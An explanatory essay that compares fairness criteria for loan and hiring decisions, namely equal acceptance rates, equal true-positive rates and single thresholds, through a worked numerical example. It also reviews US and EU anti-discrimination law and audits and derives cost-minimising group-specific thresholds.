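Even when loans are not scarce, the lender can close a gap by refusing more people. It could lower group 1's TPR to 0.60 by refusing 250 more of its members, 180 of whom would have repaid. This would close the TPR gap without benefiting anyone in group 2, which philosophers call levelling down. Hertweck and colleagues (2024) describe an extreme case in which ten people each need five units of food to survive but only forty units are available, so everyone would die if the food were shared equally, at four units each.

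### The case for equal acceptance rates

People often favor equal acceptance rates because they distrust the recorded outcomes. The acceptance-rate gap can be calculated without deciding who is qualified, so *Machine learning fairness notions*, a 2020 survey, recommends it when outcome data are flawed or biased. Gajane and Pechenizkiy (2017), in *On Formalizing Fairness in Prediction with Machine Learning*, make a similar point about employment, housing, credit and criminal justice, where researchers have documented discrimination against protected groups.

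A second reason is to correct for past injustice. As Dwork and colleagues explain, one argument for affirmative action is that unequal access to resources leaves some people's potential undeveloped. On this view, the lender should compare the strongest applicants in group 2 with the strongest in group 1, even if their scores differ, because a score of 0.6 may reflect more ability or effort in someone who started with less.

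Representation is a separate aim. A university may want a diverse student body because diversity benefits all students, and a public body may want to resemble the people it serves. Yeom and Tschantz acknowledge that their framework cannot express this aim, because representation is a property of everyone selected, taken together, not of any individual applicant.

Equal acceptance rates can also prevent some deliberate exclusion. Dwork and colleagues imagine an advertiser that shows one loan offer to people with good credit and a worse one to people with poor credit. A minority makes up 10% of the population, and 90% of its members have poor credit, compared with 10% of everyone else. To avoid the minority, the advertiser can replace the worse offer with a hostile message. This drives away most of the minority but only a small share of everyone else, while still treating people with similar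 credit alike. The advertiser could not do this if it had to show both groups the good offer at the same rate.

The best-known objection to closing the acceptance-rate gap is that a lender can do so while choosing badly. Suppose it accepts 40% of each group, picking the best-scoring applicants in group 1 and choosing at random in group 2. On average, 120 of its 400 borrowers in group 2 would repay, compared with 240 if it had picked the best-scoring applicants there too. The acceptance-rate gap is zero either way. Dwork and colleagues warn that someone could do this on purpose, to create a bad track record for the group and justify discriminating against it later. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, add that it can happen without malice when the decision-maker has little data on one of the groups.

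Choosing the best-scoring people in both groups answers the charge of careless selection. *On the (In)Compatibility between Group Fairness and Individual Fairness* (2024) points out that the most useful rule that equalizes acceptance rates treats people alike if they rank similarly within their own groups. The 300th-best applicant in group 1, with a score of 0.8, gets the same treatment as the 300th-best in group 2, with a score of 0.4. But an auditor cannot tell from the acceptance-rate gap whether the best-scoring people were chosen, and has to check who was accepted.

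A decision-maker can also exploit differences between subgroups that don't show up in a group's overall acceptance rate. In another example from Dwork and colleagues, a company advertises a product to two groups at the same rate but targets likely buyers in one and people with no interest in the other.

Hardt and colleagues' other main objection is that equal acceptance rates rule out a perfect predictor when base rates differ. In their view, a lender that accepted exactly the people who would repay could hardly count as discriminatory. This is convincing if the outcome is a fair basis for the decision. People who want to offset an unjust difference in base rates deny that it is, so the objection assumes what they dispute. The objection is stronger against people who want equal acceptance rates only because they distrust the records, since that reason would disappear if the lender knew the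 right outcome for every applicant.

Gajane and Pechenizkiy also answer the complaints that equal acceptance rates ignore merit and reduce efficiency. The merit complaint assumes that selection is otherwise based on merit, but several studies have found discrimination. Against the efficiency complaint, they cite a review by Holzer and Neumark that calls the efficiency case against affirmative action "weak at best", and an Indian study that found no loss. This evidence comes from actual affirmative-action programmes, which seldom require exactly equal acceptance rates, so it is little help in estimating how many of a lender's extra borrowers would default.

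### The case for equal true-positive rates

Supporters of equal true-positive rates think a lender has no good reason to refuse qualified people more often in one group than in the other. Hardt and colleagues add that a perfect predictor has equal true-positive rates, so better predictions make this criterion easier to satisfy.

Their other argument is about who bears the consequences of uncertainty. Under the single-threshold rule, the 120 qualified people in group 2 with low scores go without loans because the lender lacks information. The lender could instead equalize true-positive rates at 0.80 by accepting only scores of 0.8 in group 1 and all scores of 0.4 or more in group 2. It would then lend to 150 people with a score of 0.4, of whom 60 would repay and 90 would default.

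The lender now bears more of the cost, which gives it a reason to look for information that separates the 60 from the 90. Hardt and colleagues argue that without such a requirement, a company may not bother to learn how to assess a small group accurately. They describe the requirement as shifting the burden of uncertainty from the protected group to the decision-maker. The shift is incomplete in this example because 100 people in group 1 with a score of 0.6 lose their loans, though 60 of them would have repaid.

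Equal true-positive rates protect qualified people from careless selection better than equal acceptance rates do, but they do not prevent careless selection. The lender could reach a TPR of 0.80 in group 2 by accepting 800 of its members at random. Qualified people would lose nothing, but 560 borrowers would default instead of 160, which would be expensive for the lender.

Critics object that the TPR gap leaves out everyone recorded as unqualified, which in group 2 means 700 people. Some of them may be unable to repay because of earlier discrimination, and closing the gap does not help them. Gajane and Pechenizkiy link this objection to an older philosophical criticism of equality of opportunity, that fair competition does little for people whose circumstances have stunted their ambitions or limited their access to opportunities. The measure also omits people who never apply because they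 expect to be refused.

Any bias in the outcomes also biases the measure, as in the earlier example of the employer with faulty records. Hardt and colleagues accept this limitation and advise users to choose a reliable outcome before applying the criterion.

A decision-maker can change who counts as qualified. Suppose the lender raises interest rates for group 2, and 100 of the 300 people who would have repaid no longer can. If these 100 include a third of those accepted and a third of those refused, 120 of the remaining 200 qualified people get loans. The TPR is still 0.60 and the gap is still 0.30, although the lender has made group 2 worse off. An auditor should therefore ask whether the lender's terms affect repayment before treating Y as a fixed fact about each applicant.

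Corbett-Davies and Goel challenge the argument about incentives with the COMPAS data on criminal defendants. They count detention as the positive decision, so their false-positive rate is the share of harmless defendants whom the judge detains. If release counts as acceptance instead, equalizing that rate across groups closes the TPR gap. Their model ranked Black and White defendants by risk about equally well (0.76 and 0.75, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing). Harmless Black defendants still had a much higher detention rate under the model than harmless White defendants, so worse information about Black defendants did not cause the gap.

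They then made the predictions for Black defendants worse on purpose, by merging high-risk and low-risk people and giving them the same average score. Detention rates for harmless defendants became equal when the predictions for Black defendants were barely better than guessing, at 0.57. A judge who cared about public safety would have no reason to do this, and Hardt and colleagues assume a decision-maker who wants accurate results. But an agency that only had to pass an audit might find it easier to discard information than to collect more.

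### The case for leaving both gaps open

Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that the lender should usually close neither gap. In their view, a decision-maker should estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible and then apply one threshold to everyone, which holds all applicants to the same standard.

In the loan example, closing the TPR gap means refusing group 1 applicants who have a 60% chance of repaying while accepting group 2 applicants who have a 40% chance. The number of successful loans stays at 720, because 60 qualified people lose loans and 60 other qualified people gain them. A refused applicant in group 1 could reasonably ask why someone less likely to repay got a loan instead.

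Corbett-Davies and Goel give a more serious example from bail. If society is willing to detain four people to prevent one violent crime, judges should detain anyone whose risk is above 25%. To detain harmless defendants of both races at the same rate with the least overall harm, judges would have to detain White defendants above a risk of 17% and Black defendants only above 31%. (One sentence in the paper assigns these figures to the opposite groups, but this must be a slip, since the surrounding argument depends on the threshold for White defendants being too strict.) Judges would then detain some White defendants unnecessarily. They would also release some high-risk Black defendants, and if most violent crime happens within communities, Black communities would bear most of the resulting harm.

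Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that error rates are a poor guide to the standard a lender applies, because they depend on everyone's risk and not only on how the lender treats people near the threshold. Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality. Suppose another 150 people in group 2 apply, all with a score of 0.8, and 120 of them would repay. The lender accepts them without changing its rule, which raises group 2's TPR from 0.60 to 0.71 and reduces the TPR gap from 0.30 to 0.19.

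Brian Hedden makes a related argument in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021), using people who hold coins with known biases. In a version of his example that uses the loan figures, each applicant holds a coin whose chance of landing heads equals her score, the groups are in separate rooms, and the classifier predicts heads for every coin with a chance above 0.5. The predictions have the same gaps of 0.45 and 0.30, yet it is hard to see how they could be unfair to anyone. Hedden concludes that, of the standard statistical criteria, only calibration within groups could be necessary for fairness.

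However, coins differ from loan applicants in ways that matter. A coin's bias is all anyone can know about its next toss, but a lender could often learn more about an applicant. The coins' biases also have no unjust history, and predicting heads does not give anyone something they need.

In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), the legal scholar Deborah Hellman responds to the focus on calibration by arguing that a lender can use a calibrated score to decide what to believe about an applicant, but fairness is usually about how to treat her. She recommends comparing the ratio of false positives to false negatives across groups. In the loan example, the lender makes 160 mistakes in favour of group 1's applicants and 60 against them, compared with 70 in favour and 120 against in group 2. Hellman sees unequal ratios as a reason to suspect unfairness, though not as unfair in themselves.

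A single threshold is also only as fair as the scores it is applied to. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a bank that scores people by postcode and ignores their income and credit history. If the two groups in the loan example lived in separate districts, this bank would give everyone in group 1 a score of 0.6 and everyone in group 2 a score of 0.3, and both scores would be calibrated. A threshold of 0.5 would accept all of group 1 and none of group 2, so both gaps would be 1. Corbett-Davies and Goel would condemn this because the bank is ignoring useful information. An outsider who saw only the scores might not know that, but the gaps would at least give her a reason to ask what information the bank used.

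*Quantifying Infra-Marginality and Its Trade-off with Group Fairness*, a 2019 paper, measures how far a classifier departs from the single-threshold ideal and proves that a highly accurate classifier must be close to that ideal. Better information can therefore help both sides of the dispute over the TPR gap.

Corbett-Davies and Goel allow exceptions to the single threshold, such as when a lender has too little money for all its good applicants or when a decision affects people other than the applicant. A decision can also harm some people more than others, and they suggest that a judge might use a higher detention threshold for single parents. These exceptions leave room for group-specific thresholds in many of the cases where people want them, provided that the decision-maker justifies the thresholds by their consequences and not by a target for the gap.

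### The same dispute in the 1970s

Psychologists had a very similar argument about educational and employment tests half a century ago. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (2018) traces it to Anne Cleary's criterion, which was whether a test score predicts the same later performance for members of different groups. In 1971, Robert Thorndike objected that fairness also depends on how an employer or college uses the test. He proposed that each group's share of acceptances be proportional to the share of its members who would succeed.

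Thorndike also briefly noted that one could reverse Cleary's question and ask what scores successful people had obtained. Richard Darlington and Nancy Cole developed this idea. Cole's version, published in 1973, requires successful people in every group to have the same chance of selection, which is the same criterion as equal opportunity.

The loan example satisfies each of the three criteria under a different rule:

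| Criterion | A rule that satisfies it | Acceptance-rate gap | TPR gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleary | Accept scores of 0.5 or more in both groups | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Thorndike | Accept the best 60% of group 1 and the best 30% of group 2 | 0.30 | 0.13 |
| Cole | Accept the best 60% of group 1 and the best 40% of group 2 | 0.20 | 0 |

Cleary's position is close to the modern case for leaving both gaps open. Thorndike's criterion has fewer supporters today, but the rule in the table departs from equal acceptance rates as far as Yeom and Tschantz would allow if the records are accurate. More than forty years before similar results about COMPAS, Darlington proved that Cleary's and Thorndike's criteria conflict except in special cases.

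### Two explanations for the same data

An auditor cannot settle the dispute by studying the decisions more closely. Hardt and colleagues prove this by constructing two causal scenarios that produce identical data, with the groups coded as +1 and −1.

In the first scenario, group membership affects whether people repay, and repayment habits show up in their financial records. Among people with the same repayment outcome, the records do not depend on group. The most accurate score uses both a person's record and their group, which looks like profiling.

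In the second story, group membership affects wealth, and wealth alone determines the chance of repayment. The most accurate score is a person's wealth, and the lender doesn't need to know that person's group.

Two applicants show how the stories match:

| | Applicant in group +1 | Applicant in group −1 |
|---|---|---|
| First story: financial record | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second story: wealth | 1.5 | −0.5 |
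| Most accurate score, in both stories | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Chance of repaying, in both stories | 95% | 27% |
| Best score that satisfies equalized odds, in both stories | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The proof has three steps:

1. Hardt and colleagues choose the distribution of wealth in each group to match the distribution of the most accurate score in the first story.
2. In both stories, the chance of repaying is 1/(1 + e^(−2 × score)), whatever the person's group. Group, score and outcome therefore have the same joint distribution.
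3. In both stories, the best equalized-odds score is the most accurate score minus the group's code, so its distribution is the same too.

Any test that uses only groups, outcomes and scores, or decisions based on those scores, must therefore give the same result in both stories, even though they differ morally. In the first story, the equalized-odds score treats people with the same financial record alike and seems plainly fairer than the alternative. In the second, it raises the poorer applicant's score and lowers the richer one's because of their groups, a form of affirmative action that some people would welcome and others would call discrimination.

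Collecting more columns of data does not solve the problem. Even if the auditor has every applicant's group, financial record and wealth, wealth is always the sum of the other two numbers, and both causal stories remain possible. The loan example has the same ambiguity. An applicant in group 2 might have a score of 0.4 because she has few savings, or because the model lowered her score for being in group 2.

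Hardt and colleagues therefore treat a violation of their criterion as a reason to investigate, not as proof of unfairness. In *Fairness Research For Machine Learning Should Integrate Societal Considerations*, Bian and You (2025) complain of meeting computer scientists, including peer reviewers, who think social questions are not their job. Hardt and colleagues' result bears on this complaint because an auditor who uses only the mathematics cannot tell profiling from an accurate assessment of wealth.

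To tell the stories apart, she would need evidence about causes, such as whether people in group 2 become more likely to repay when their incomes rise for unrelated reasons. If they do, the second story becomes more plausible, but the lender still has to decide whether to offset a difference in wealth it did not create.

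## What discrimination law and official audits measure

American law on unequal results starts with acceptance rates. Evidence about who was qualified usually comes later, in the employer's defence, and seldom as a true-positive-rate gap.

The law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating someone differently because of race, sex or another protected attribute. Disparate impact means using a rule that is neutral on its face but disadvantages one group more than others, and a claimant can prove it without showing intent. The Supreme Court recognized disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). The company had required a high-school diploma and a passing score on a general intelligence test, which kept out more Black applicants and had little to do with job performance. In 1991 Congress added disparate impact to Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the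 main federal law on employment discrimination.

### The four-fifths rule

In 1978 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and three other federal agencies adopted the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures*. Under their best-known provision, an employer divides each group's acceptance rate by the highest group's rate. The agencies generally regard a ratio below four-fifths (0.8) as evidence of "adverse impact", and generally do not regard a higher ratio as such evidence.

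The rule covers hiring, promotion and similar decisions, but not loans, so suppose the 2,000 people in the running example are applying for jobs and Y = 1 means a person would do the job well. Under the single-threshold rule, the ratio is 0.25/0.70 = 0.36. To reach 0.8 without hiring fewer people from group 1, the employer would have to accept 560 people from group 2 instead of 250, although only 300 people in group 2 are qualified. Even an employer that hired exactly the qualified people would have a ratio of 0.50.

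A ratio below 0.8 is therefore a poor definition of discrimination, and the agencies never meant it as one. Under the Guidelines, a smaller difference can still count if it is both statistically and practically significant, or if the employer discouraged one group from applying. A larger difference may not count if the numbers are too small, since the sampling error of the ratio can then be large, or if a recruitment drive brought in an unusual pool of applicants. For example, an employer that advertised heavily to group 2 might attract many low-scoring applicants, which would lower its ratio even though it treated nobody worse.

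The four-fifths rule also differs from demographic parity. Acceptance rates of 0.70 and 0.56 satisfy the rule despite a gap of 0.14. Machine-learning papers often call a model fair if the ratio of its acceptance rates exceeds 0.8, a practice that Fairlearn's documentation criticizes at length. The threshold has no legal standing outside American federal employment law, so a developer who relies on it elsewhere may overestimate her legal protection. Even under that law, a claimant must connect the ratio to something the employer did.

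The ratio can differ between one step of a hiring process and the final result. The agencies usually take no action over individual steps if the overall result is acceptable. The Supreme Court was stricter in *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), where 54% of Black candidates and 80% of White candidates passed a written test for promotion, a ratio of 0.68. The state then promoted 23% of the Black candidates and 14% of the White ones, but the Court held that the Black candidates who had failed the test could still challenge it. An employer that uses a model only to shortlist people should therefore check the shortlist as well as the final hires.

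### Evidence about qualified applicants

A disparate-impact case under Title VII has up to three stages, which Cen, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints*, set out for automated systems:

1. The claimant shows that a particular practice causes a disparity.
2. The employer shows that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity".
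3. If the employer succeeds, the claimant can still win by proving that a less discriminatory alternative would serve the employer equally well and that the employer refuses to adopt it.

Qualifications can matter as early as the first stage. In *Wards Cove v. Atonio* (1989), workers at an Alaskan salmon cannery pointed out that the unskilled jobs went mostly to non-White people and the better jobs mostly to White people. The Supreme Court wanted the racial makeup of the better jobs compared with that of the people qualified for them. "Qualified" here means having the training or credentials a job requires, which an employer can check before hiring. Comparing acceptance rates among qualified people falls somewhere between the acceptance-rate gap and the true-positive-rate gap, because some qualified people would still do the job badly.

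Actual job performance enters at the second stage, where an employer can defend a test under the Guidelines with a study showing that scores are related to performance, normally at the 5% significance level. The scores in the running example should pass easily. The Guidelines also generally ask large employers to investigate whether a test is unfair, which it may be if one group scores lower and the differences in scores "are not reflected in differences in a measure of ...". In the example, each group's average score equals its base rate, 0.60 in group 1 and 0.30 in group 2, so the test is fair by this standard despite a TPR gap of 0.30. The standard is much closer to Cleary's criterion than to Cole's, which matches equal opportunity.

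These studies are missing the same outcomes as any estimate of the TPR gap, and the Guidelines do not require employers to hire extra people for a study. The Guidelines do warn that results can mislead when one group's scores cover a narrow range, and that supervisors' ratings may be biased.

The third stage is often the hardest for a claimant. In the running example, she might propose lowering the common threshold to 0.3. The employer would then accept 800 people from group 1 and 400 from group 2, and the ratio would rise from 0.36 to 0.50. But 150 of the 250 extra employees would do the job badly, so the employer would deny that the alternative is equally good. A more promising alternative would be to use new information that distinguishes those who would do the job well from those who would do it badly among people who score 0.4.

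A claimant challenging a large AI model may lack the money, data and expertise to build an alternative, and the employer may refuse access to its model as a trade secret. Cen and colleagues propose estimating the best available trade-off between accuracy and the acceptance-rate gap from as few as seven small models, then extrapolating to the size of the disputed one. If the disputed model falls far short of the estimated trade-off, a better one should exist. The claimant would still need some of the employer's training data and an estimate of the model's size. Cen and colleagues tested the method on synthetic data, and a court might want to see an actual alternative model rather than a prediction that one exists.

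### Different thresholds for different groups

The employer could raise the ratio much further by setting a lower threshold for group 2. In the United States, however, Title VII has since 1991 forbidden employers to "use different cutoff scores for" employment tests on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act similarly prohibits lenders from treating applicants differently on such grounds, with an exception for special credit programmes that serve disadvantaged groups. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) proposed to narrow this exception in November 2025.

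An employer that reacts to a low ratio can thus break the law while trying to obey it. This happened to the city of New Haven, Connecticut, after it gave firefighters an exam for promotion to captain. The pass rate was 64% for White candidates and 37.5% for Black and Hispanic candidates, a ratio of 0.59. The city feared a disparate-impact suit and threw out the results, and firefighters who had done well sued for disparate treatment. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled for the firefighters. The Court held that an employer may take such a step only if it has a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact, and a low ratio alone does not provide one.

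The law is less clear about what a developer may do before anyone has applied. She might have two equally accurate models, neither of which uses race, and pick the one with the higher ratio. Every applicant then faces the same rule, and in *Ricci* the Court said that employers may consider how to give everyone a fair opportunity while they are designing a test. The third stage of a disparate-impact case seems to require this choice.

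In *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel takes the stricter view that even a neutral measure is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to change the racial balance. But the opinion also treats an employer's refusal to adopt an equally effective alternative with less disparate impact as a sign of bad intent. Taken literally, these two positions could put a developer at fault whichever model she chose. The safest course is probably to look for better predictors of everyone's performance and to record race-neutral reasons for each change.

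Voluntary affirmative action gives employers little more leeway. The Supreme Court has allowed temporary, narrowly tailored plans to correct a manifest imbalance in a traditionally segregated job category, as the employers' association ASE explains in *What's New at the EEOC*. The Office of Legal Counsel doubts that those decisions, from 1979 and 1987, would survive today. The EEOC has rescinded its guidelines on such plans. The law firm AGG writes in *What Employers Need to Know About the EEOC's Rescission of Affirmative Action* that this does not make the plans illegal, but that employers who relied on the guidelines have lost a safe harbour.

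### Federal policy since April 2025

On 23 April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*, which commits the government to ending disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". Under the order, agencies must give disparate-impact cases low priority. The Leadership Conference's *Trump's Executive Order*, a critique by a coalition of civil-rights groups, lists the EEOC and the CFPB among the agencies affected.

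Credit regulators soon followed the order. In July 2025 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, told its examiners to stop looking for disparate impact. In November the CFPB proposed removing disparate impact from the regulation that implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The Fair Housing Act also covers home loans, and the Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims under it in 2015.

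For employment, the decisive document is the opinion that the Office of Legal Counsel sent to the EEOC on 9 June 2026. It concludes that the 1978 Guidelines are unconstitutional because they put pressure on employers to make decisions by race. Nearly every hiring process has an unequal impact on some group, the argument runs, and an employer that wants to avoid lawsuits will be tempted to hire by quota. To prevent this, the Office of Legal Counsel would limit disparate-impact liability to practices that suggest a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination. It makes each stage of a case harder for the claimant:

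| Stage | Under the 1978 Guidelines | Under the 2026 opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Disparity | A ratio below 0.8 is generally evidence of adverse impact | The claimant must prove that the specific practice caused the disparity |
| Justification | The employer normally backs the test with a validation study | Aptitude tests, background checks and the like are presumed job-related |
| Alternative | The employer should look for one as part of its study | The claimant must prove that one exists and is equally effective |

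*Ricci* and the 2015 housing case, where the Court warned against liability based on statistics alone, support the opinion's concern about quotas. Its account of justification is more open to dispute. Duke Power lost *Griggs* even though the lower courts had found no discriminatory intent. Congress also stated in 1991 that it wanted "business necessity" to have the meaning it had before *Wards Cove*. The Office of Legal Counsel replies that Duke Power's history of segregation made intent a serious possibility in *Griggs*, and that later decisions call for a narrower reading.

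Lawyers disagree about which agencies the opinion binds. Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* describes it as binding only on the EEOC, which requested it, while the National Law Review's *DOJ Reinterprets Title VII Disparate Impact* (2026) describes it as binding on all federal agencies. The opinion is not a court ruling and leaves private and state-law claims in place, as another National Law Review article (2026) notes, so an employer that stopped checking its ratios could still lose in court. Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) reports that former agency leaders consider the opinion a risk to employers.

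The EEOC also plans to rescind its part of the Guidelines, and Law360 reports in *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* that the proposal has gone to the White House for review. According to the National Law Review, the official agenda projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027. On that timetable, the four-fifths rule is still in the Guidelines in December 2026, and the EEOC says that other agencies could keep using it after the rescission. In July the EEOC (2026) proposed to end the reports in which employers count their staff by race and sex, which would leave outsiders with less data for computing any ratio.

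### New York City's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, forbids employers to use an automated tool for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results.

The main figure is the impact ratio, calculated as in the four-fifths rule. The auditor reports it by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of these, such as Hispanic women. The single-threshold rule would have an impact ratio of 1.00 for group 1 and 0.36 for group 2. The city sets no minimum ratio, so an employer may publish a ratio of 0.36 and keep using the tool, subject to ordinary discrimination laws.

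When a tool only gives scores and a recruiter makes the decision, the auditor replaces the acceptance rate with the share of each group that scores above the median of everyone assessed. The median of the 2,000 scores is 0.4, so 70% of group 1 and 25% of group 2 are above it, and the ratio is again 0.36, by coincidence. If the recruiter accepted only people with a score of 0.8, the ratio of acceptance rates would be 0.15/0.60 = 0.25, but the published figure would still be 0.36.

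The audit does not have to include a true-positive rate, so an employer could improve its published ratio by hiring at random from group 2, and the required figures would not show it.

Some states have also extended their discrimination laws to AI. An Illinois law that took effect on 1 January 2026 bars employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating against a protected group, whatever the intent, but it does not specify a statistic for measuring that effect. Under California regulations in force since October 2025, whether an employer tested for bias can count as evidence in a discrimination case.

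### Indirect discrimination and the AI Act in Europe

European Union law makes a similar distinction between direct and indirect discrimination. The Race Equality Directive of 2000 covers jobs and services such as loans. Under the directive, a neutral rule is indirectly discriminatory if it puts people of one ethnic origin at a "particular disadvantage", unless the rule pursues a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. As in the United States, evidence that a score predicts repayment is relevant mainly to the justification. The necessity requirement is demanding, and a lender may have to explain why a less harmful method would not work.

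The directive has no equivalent of the 0.8 threshold. National courts judge the facts and may rely on statistics or other evidence, since many disputed rules lack usable data. The EU's Court of Justice has also avoided fixing a limit. In *Seymour-Smith* (1999), it considered a British rule that employees could claim unfair dismissal only after two years in a job. In 1985, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met this condition. The Court thought the difference did not seem considerable, but added that a smaller one could be enough if it persisted for a long time, and left the decision to the British courts. The women's rate divided by the men's is 0.89. For those who failed to qualify, 22.6% of men and 31.1% of women, the men's rate divided by the women's is 0.73. A European four-fifths rule would have had to specify which ratio to use, because only the second is below 0.8.

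The EU's AI Act of 2024 classes AI systems that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Their developers must examine training and testing data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and take steps to detect, prevent and reduce them. In exceptional cases, they may process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, to do so. The Act does not specify which gap to measure or how large a gap is acceptable. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU negotiators agreed in May 2026 to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit. The rules on indirect discrimination apply in the meantime.

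Group-specific thresholds are risky in Europe too, because they count as direct discrimination unless they qualify as "positive action". In *Test-Achats* (2011), the Court of Justice struck down an exemption that let insurers charge men and women different premiums, even where the statistics supported the difference. The Court has also set limits on positive action in public jobs. In *Marschall* (1997), it allowed an employer to prefer women among equally qualified candidates, provided that a man's individual circumstances could outweigh the preference. In *Abrahamsson* (2000), it rejected a Swedish rule that gave posts to adequately qualified women ahead of better-qualified men.

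If a court applied the same reasoning to loans, a lender might be able to favour group 2 when choosing between two applicants who both score 0.6. But it could hardly accept group 2 applicants who score 0.4 while refusing group 1 applicants who score 0.6, as closing the TPR gap required in the earlier example.

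## Setting thresholds to close a gap, and the cost

Suppose a lender has decided which gap to close and may legally use a different threshold for each group. Many rules would close the gap, including refusing every applicant. The lender presumably wants the rule that costs it least, which it can find with a short calculation.

Suppose the lender gains 1 on each loan that is repaid and loses 1 on each default. The expected profit from an applicant with score s is s − (1 − s) = 2s − 1, which is 0.6 for a score of 0.8, 0.2 for 0.6, −0.2 for 0.4 and −0.8 for 0.1. A lender with no fairness constraint accepts every applicant with a positive expected profit, which gives the single-threshold rule. Under this rule, 720 loans are repaid and 230 default, so the lender earns 490.

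Different gains and losses change the threshold but not the method. Baumann, Hannák and Heitz give the general formula in *Enforcing Group Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*. If a good loan brings α and a bad one brings β (a negative number), the lender should accept anyone whose chance of repaying exceeds −β/(α − β). For the lender in the simulation by Wattenberg and colleagues, this gives the break-even point of 0.7.

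When the gain and the loss are equal, the most profitable rule is also the most accurate, because under any rule the number of correct decisions equals the lender's profit plus the number of unqualified applicants, 1,100.

### A price on the gap

Under a fairness constraint, the lender can no longer judge each application separately, because whether it should accept someone in group 2 depends on how many people it accepts in group 1. The Lagrange multiplier, a standard device from calculus, avoids this problem by replacing the constraint with a penalty on the gap.

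Suppose a regulator allows any acceptance-rate gap but charges the lender λ times its size, and pays the lender if the gap is negative. If each group has 1,000 applicants, accepting one more person in group 1 widens the gap by 1/1,000 and costs the lender λ/1,000. Accepting one more person in group 2 narrows the gap and saves the same amount. The lender can therefore judge applications one at a time again, accepting anyone whose expected profit is positive after the charge or saving.

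As λ rises, the lender accepts fewer people in group 1 and more in group 2, until the gap reaches zero. The resulting rule is the most profitable rule with no gap. The lender chose it to earn as much as possible after charges, and rules with no gap incur no charge, so the lender would have chosen a more profitable rule with no gap if one existed.

*Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing* (Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban, 2024) proves a general version that covers both the acceptance-rate gap and the TPR gap. The proof derives it from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result on how to design a statistical test that detects as many real effects as possible while keeping false alarms below a fixed limit. The lender's problem has the same structure, since the lender wants as much profit as possible while keeping the gap below a fixed limit.

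### Equal acceptance rates

Let n₁ and n₂ be the numbers of applicants in the two groups. The lender accepts someone in group 1 if 2s − 1 is greater than λ/n₁, and someone in group 2 if 2s − 1 is greater than −λ/n₂. The thresholds are therefore

group 1: 1/2 + λ/(2n₁)

group 2: 1/2 − λ/(2n₂)

(One corollary in the paper by Zeng and colleagues leaves out the 2 in front of the group size, but their main theorem has it.)

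In the loan example, λ is 600, and the thresholds are 0.8 for group 1 and 0.2 for group 2. The lender accepts the 400 people in group 2 who score 0.4 or more. In group 1, 600 people score 0.8, which is right at the threshold. Each brings an expected profit of 0.6 and a charge of 0.6, so the lender is indifferent to accepting them and picks 400 of them at random. This equal-acceptance rule earns 240 from group 1 and 80 from group 2, or 320 in total.

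Adding people in pairs, one from each group, gives the same answer without algebra. Starting with the highest scores, the first 150 pairs bring the lender 1.2 each, the next 100 bring 0.8 and the next 150 bring 0.4. The next pairs would each combine a score of 0.8 in group 1 with a score of 0.1 in group 2 and lose the lender 0.2, so the lender stops at 400 pairs.

The lottery looks odd because 200 people in group 1 are refused loans that others with the same score receive. If scores had many possible values, few people would be exactly at the threshold, and the lender could avoid most of the lottery.

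Group sizes have a large effect on the thresholds. If group 2 had only 100 applicants, with the same mix of scores, its threshold would move ten times as far as group 1's. The best rule would have λ = 80 and thresholds of 0.54 for group 1 and 0.1 for group 2. The lender would treat group 1 exactly as before and accept 70 of the 100 applicants in group 2, including half of those who score 0.1. Of those 70, 43 would default, but the lender would still lose less than by refusing hundreds of good applicants in group 1.

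### Equal true-positive rates

For the TPR gap, the charge depends on how likely the applicant is to be qualified. Accepting someone in group 1 with a score of s adds s qualified borrowers on average, which raises the group's TPR by s/600. In group 2, with only 300 qualified people, the same acceptance raises the TPR by s/300. If q₁ and q₂ are the numbers of qualified people, the thresholds are

group 1: 1/(2 − λ/q₁)

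group 2: 1/(2 + λ/q₂)

With λ = 300, the thresholds are 0.67 for group 1 and 0.33 for group 2. The lender accepts the 600 people in group 1 who score 0.8 and the 400 people in group 2 who score 0.4 or more. Both true-positive rates are 0.80, and the lender earns 360 + 80 = 440. Nobody scores exactly at either threshold, so this equal-TPR rule needs no lottery. Because the scores take only four values, any λ between 200 and 450 leads to the same decisions.

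| Rule | Accepted in groups 1 and 2 | TPR in groups 1 and 2 | Acceptance-rate gap | TPR gap | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-threshold | 700, 250 | 0.90, 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 490 |
| Equal-TPR | 600, 400 | 0.80, 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 | 440 |
| Equal-acceptance | 400, 400 | 0.53, 0.80 | 0 | −0.27 | 320 |

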